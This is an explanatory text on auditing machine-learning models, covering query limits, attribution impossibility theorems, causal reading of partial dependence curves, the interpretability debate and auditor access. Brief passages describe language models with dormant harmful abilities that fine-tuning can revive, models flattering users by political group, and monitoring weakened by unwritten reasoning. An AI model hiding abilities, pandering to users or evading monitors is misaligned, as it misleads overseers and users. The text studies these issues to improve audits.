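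*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. One useful assumption is a limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose the score cannot change by more than 1 per unit of a feature, and an analyst wants to know whether it moves by 0.01 or more anywhere in the 0.05 units above a patient's value. If it does, it must differ from its starting value over a stretch at least 0.01 wide. That stretch is at least a fifth of the range, so ten random queries within the range would all miss it at most 11 percent of the time.

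The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers ten pixels where an X-ray might carry a watermark. Under a similar assumption, about 20,000 queries give a better than 90 percent chance of detecting that the model responds to those pixels. The argument fails for decision trees, whose scores can jump at any threshold, and for yes-or-no features, which have no intermediate values.

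Someone can also deliberately build a model so that its curves conceal some of its behaviour.

### The same outputs from different procedures

Even if an analyst could try every input, they still wouldn't know the model's internal procedure. For example, if two yes-or-no features are coded as 0 and 1, a program that takes the smaller value and a program that multiplies the two give the same output for every input.

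| x₁ | x₂ | Smaller value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There are no other inputs to try, and the programs agree on all four. An analyst with this table knows exactly what each program computes but cannot tell which one is which. If the programs also accepted fractions, entering 0.5 twice would separate them, because the smaller value is 0.5 and the product is 0.25. But some procedures agree on all numbers. Multiplying x₁ by x₂ gives the same result as

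((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) / 4

and, apart from rounding errors, no query can distinguish the two.

The difference matters when someone changes the model or gives it new kinds of input. If a hospital replaced its yes-or-no drug entries with doses between 0 and 1, the two programs in the table would start to give different outputs. Casper and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which further training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's training not to produce harmful content. Before that further training, ordinary queries may not distinguish a model that has lost a harmful ability from one in which the ability is dormant.

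Even if a rule list reproduces a network's labels for 91 percent of patients, this high fidelity is no evidence that the network goes through a list of rules in order.

### An impossibility theorem for attributions

Analysts often judge how a model would respond to a change without querying it, by looking at feature attributions, which divide a single prediction among the features, as SHAP does. They may take a positive attribution for glucose to mean that raising glucose would raise the score, and an attribution of zero to mean that glucose makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that neither conclusion is safe for any attribution method that has two properties:

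- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score over the background data.
- **Linearity.** If the model is additive, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own part of the model were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the case being explained.

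A model with one feature, glucose level, shows what goes wrong. Suppose a patient's level is 150, and the background cases are split evenly between 100 and 200.

| Glucose | Score from model R | Score from model F |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 140 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 160 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The average background score is 0.30 in both models, so any complete method gives glucose an attribution of 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 in both. Yet raising the patient's glucose to 160 raises the score in model R and lowers it in model F. The attribution doesn't show this difference because it compares the patient with distant background cases, but querying the model once at 160 shows the effect of this small change.

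The theorem extends this to models with many features if the feature can vary continuously around the case and some of the background data lie outside the range of values in question. The type of model must also be flexible enough to follow any pattern near the case and to consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't.

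Suppose an analyst uses only the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls near a case. The theorem shows that the analyst's chance of being right about the rising model they are most likely to misjudge, plus their chance of being right about the falling model they are most likely to misjudge, cannot exceed 1. A coin toss achieves the same total, because it has a 0.5 chance of being right about each model.

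Because this result covers only the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions work well on the models people actually train. They used ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and recorded whether raising or lowering it led to a higher output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted these results about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and the model's slope at the case were sometimes much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

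Selbæk and Hammer got good results from curves built from SHAP values, which seems to conflict with this. But their test measured how well the curves predicted the level of the score across many cases, which is little evidence that the curves can predict the direction of a small change in one case.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents another impossibility result, in which attributions to single features fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Attributions to groups of features can succeed for these functions, which is a further reason to treat correlated features together.

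Individual curves avoid the problem because they record the model's responses directly. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then querying the model until the answer is clear.

### When a curve describes a cause

Zhao and Hastie set out three requirements for reading a partial dependence curve as a causal effect in the world. The model must predict well, the analyst must know enough about the subject to draw a diagram of what causes what, and there must be suitable plots, such as partial dependence and individual curves. The diagram must satisfy computer scientist Judea Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires that the model's other features are not effects of the feature under study and that together they block every path through a common cause of that feature and the outcome.

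In an invented example of a missing common cause, a hospital treats 200 patients with an infection. Doctors give one drug mainly to the severely ill, and the drug has no effect on survival.

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| All | 42 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

If the drug is the model's only feature, the predicted risk of death is 0.42 with it and 0.18 without it. The partial dependence curve rises by 0.24, so the drug appears to raise the risk of death. A model that also has severity as a feature predicts a risk of 0.1 for mildly ill patients and 0.5 for severely ill patients, with or without the drug. Its curve for the drug is flat at 0.30, which correctly shows no effect. Both models describe the data accurately, so someone has to know how doctors decide who gets the drug to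 realize that severity is missing from the smaller model.

Adding severity helps only because some patients in each group took the drug and some did not. If every severely ill patient had taken it and no mildly ill patient had, the second model's curve would depend entirely on extrapolation.

Adding features to a model can also change which effect its curves show. In data on Boston house prices, homes further from the city's employment centres were more expensive. When Zhao and Hastie held the other features fixed in a random forest, the predicted price tended to fall with distance. They think the raw trend reflects the total effect of distance, which may work partly through crime and other differences between districts. The forest's curves suggest that people will pay more to live near the employment centres when districts are otherwise alike. An analyst who reported those curves as "the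 effect of distance" would have got the direction of the total effect wrong.

A model can also predict a cause from its effect. A teacher could train a model to estimate students' hours of study from their grades. The curve would rise with grades, but giving a student extra points would not increase the hours they had studied.

Models that predict well can still produce partial dependence curves with different shapes. In data on cars, three types of model gave different trends in fuel economy as acceleration changed. Zhao and Hastie conclude that the curves can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised trial or a carefully designed observational study.

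### The dispute over explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as bail and parole, people should use models they can understand instead of trying to explain black boxes. In her view, any explanation of a black box must be wrong for some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected cannot know whether theirs is one of those cases.

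This is a strong objection to surrogates but a weaker one to curves. A patient's individual curve matches the model exactly at every value queried, although it covers only a tiny part of the model. Rudin acknowledges something similar when she suggests calling misleading explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", since many of them show how predictions relate to features but not how the model computes those predictions.

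Rudin also denies that accurate models have to be hard to read, at least when the data consist of meaningful features in a table. A list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If staff enter each factor wrongly 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of forms would contain at least one error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, whereas anyone who read the three rules would see what they leave out.

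Selbæk and Hammer think their results lean in favor of black boxes, because their black boxes ranked cases slightly better than an additive model did. They add that this does not settle the dispute, which is also about whether people can audit and contest decisions. Rudin had already objected to comparisons on fixed data sets. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set. Being able to interpret the results let the team correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions significantly in a way that a comparison on fixed data would miss.

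*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's calculation. Doctors also rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement. On this view, users need a functional understanding of the system, which includes being able to predict how its output will change with its input. The paper cites an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations improved this ability. It also cites a study by Senoner and colleagues (2024) in which highlighting the relevant parts of chest X-rays made teams of radiologists and AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions.

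The same article also lists less encouraging results from some experiments, in which explanations made people rely too much on the system or lowered the team's accuracy, and explanations with no content produced about as much trust as real ones. In the experiments by Kaur and colleagues, charts also led practitioners to quick and less accurate answers. A developer who claims that a display helps users predict the model should therefore test that display on its intended users.

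*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a narrower case for using explanations in science. It separates understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon the model predicts, and argues that an approximate explanation can improve understanding of the phenomenon if it leads to hypotheses that scientists then test. This is reasonable for a laboratory, but it offers little to a judge or doctor who has to act before anyone has tested the hypotheses.

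The dispute looks different depending on who needs the explanation. A nurse who has corrected a mistyped glucose value wants to know whether the patient's label changes, and can find out exactly with a single query. A defendant who wants to challenge a score needs to see the calculation, including factors that nobody thought to vary. For the defendant, Rudin's argument is hard to rebut, especially when three rules predict as well as the model that produced the score.

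### What access to the internals adds

For some models, inspecting the internal structure quickly answers questions that queries cannot. A program can check in seconds whether any tree in a forest splits on postcode. If none does, the forest does not use postcode. If at least one does, the analyst still has to find out whether the split ever changes the score.

Large neural networks are harder to inspect. Casper and colleagues describe several advantages of white-box access, which lets auditors read a network's weights and internal activity and train it further. Auditors can search for inputs that make the network fail by using its gradients, which show how a tiny change in each input affects the output. On images, this works much better than an unguided search. Further training can reveal dormant abilities.

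Internal activity can also provide evidence that something is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a language model gives conservatives and liberals different answers to please them. The auditor can query the model, but can only collect examples in which this doesn't happen. If a separate classifier cannot predict a user's group from the model's internal activity, that is stronger evidence that the model will not adapt its answers this way. It is not proof, because the classifier may be too simple to detect the information. If the classifier does detect it, the model may still not be using it.

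Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how developers built and deployed a system, such as its training data and documentation. In the hospital study, for example, auditors could not have learned from the network's weights that doctors entered the diagnoses too late.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Queries provide evidence about the actual system, work for any type of model and show how the system would behave in practice. Stronger access carries additional risks, so the paper considers when auditors need it. Casper and colleagues propose supervised remote access, secure rooms and confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors to address concerns about leaks.

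As of December 2026, nobody can fully explain how a large neural network works, even with complete access. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team describes moving away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, and towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Its tools for translating internal activity into text are useful for monitoring, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly solving problems.

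Neither change is a reason to go back to queries alone. Lindsey warns that people may catch fewer problems by reading models' outputs and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

### Wording for a report

A report on queries should name the model version, the cases, the values tried and the features held fixed. Verbs such as "ignores", "checks" and "considers" need particular care because they suggest that the analyst knows how the model works internally. Claiming to explain a stated set of predictions is safer than claiming to explain the model as a whole.

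Readers can also infer too much from numbers. In the four-patient example, a report can state how far the 70-year-old's score falls when glucose drops from 170 to 100, but it should not attribute the whole fall to glucose, because part of it depends on the patient's age.

| Type of claim | A report may write | A report may not write |
|---|---|---|
| One case | "Entering 100 instead of 170 for glucose, with nothing else changed, lowered this patient's score from 0.9 to 0.2." | "Glucose alone contributes 0.7 to this patient's score." |
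| Average response | "Averaged over these four patients, the score is 0.55 higher at glucose 160 than at 100." | "High glucose raises a patient's score by 0.55." |
| Disuse | "Changing the postcode to the values we tried changed no score in 3,000 randomly chosen records. We estimate that these changes affect fewer than one in 1,000 such records." | "The model ignores postcode." (Unless someone has checked its internals.) |
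| Internal procedure | "A list of 22 rules gives the same label as the network for 91 percent of these patients." | "The network first checks whether glucose is above 176." |
| Cause in the world | "The model gives lower scores at lower glucose values. We have not tested whether lowering patients' glucose reduces their risk." | "Lowering this patient's glucose to 100 would cut the risk of diabetes from 0.9 to 0.2." |
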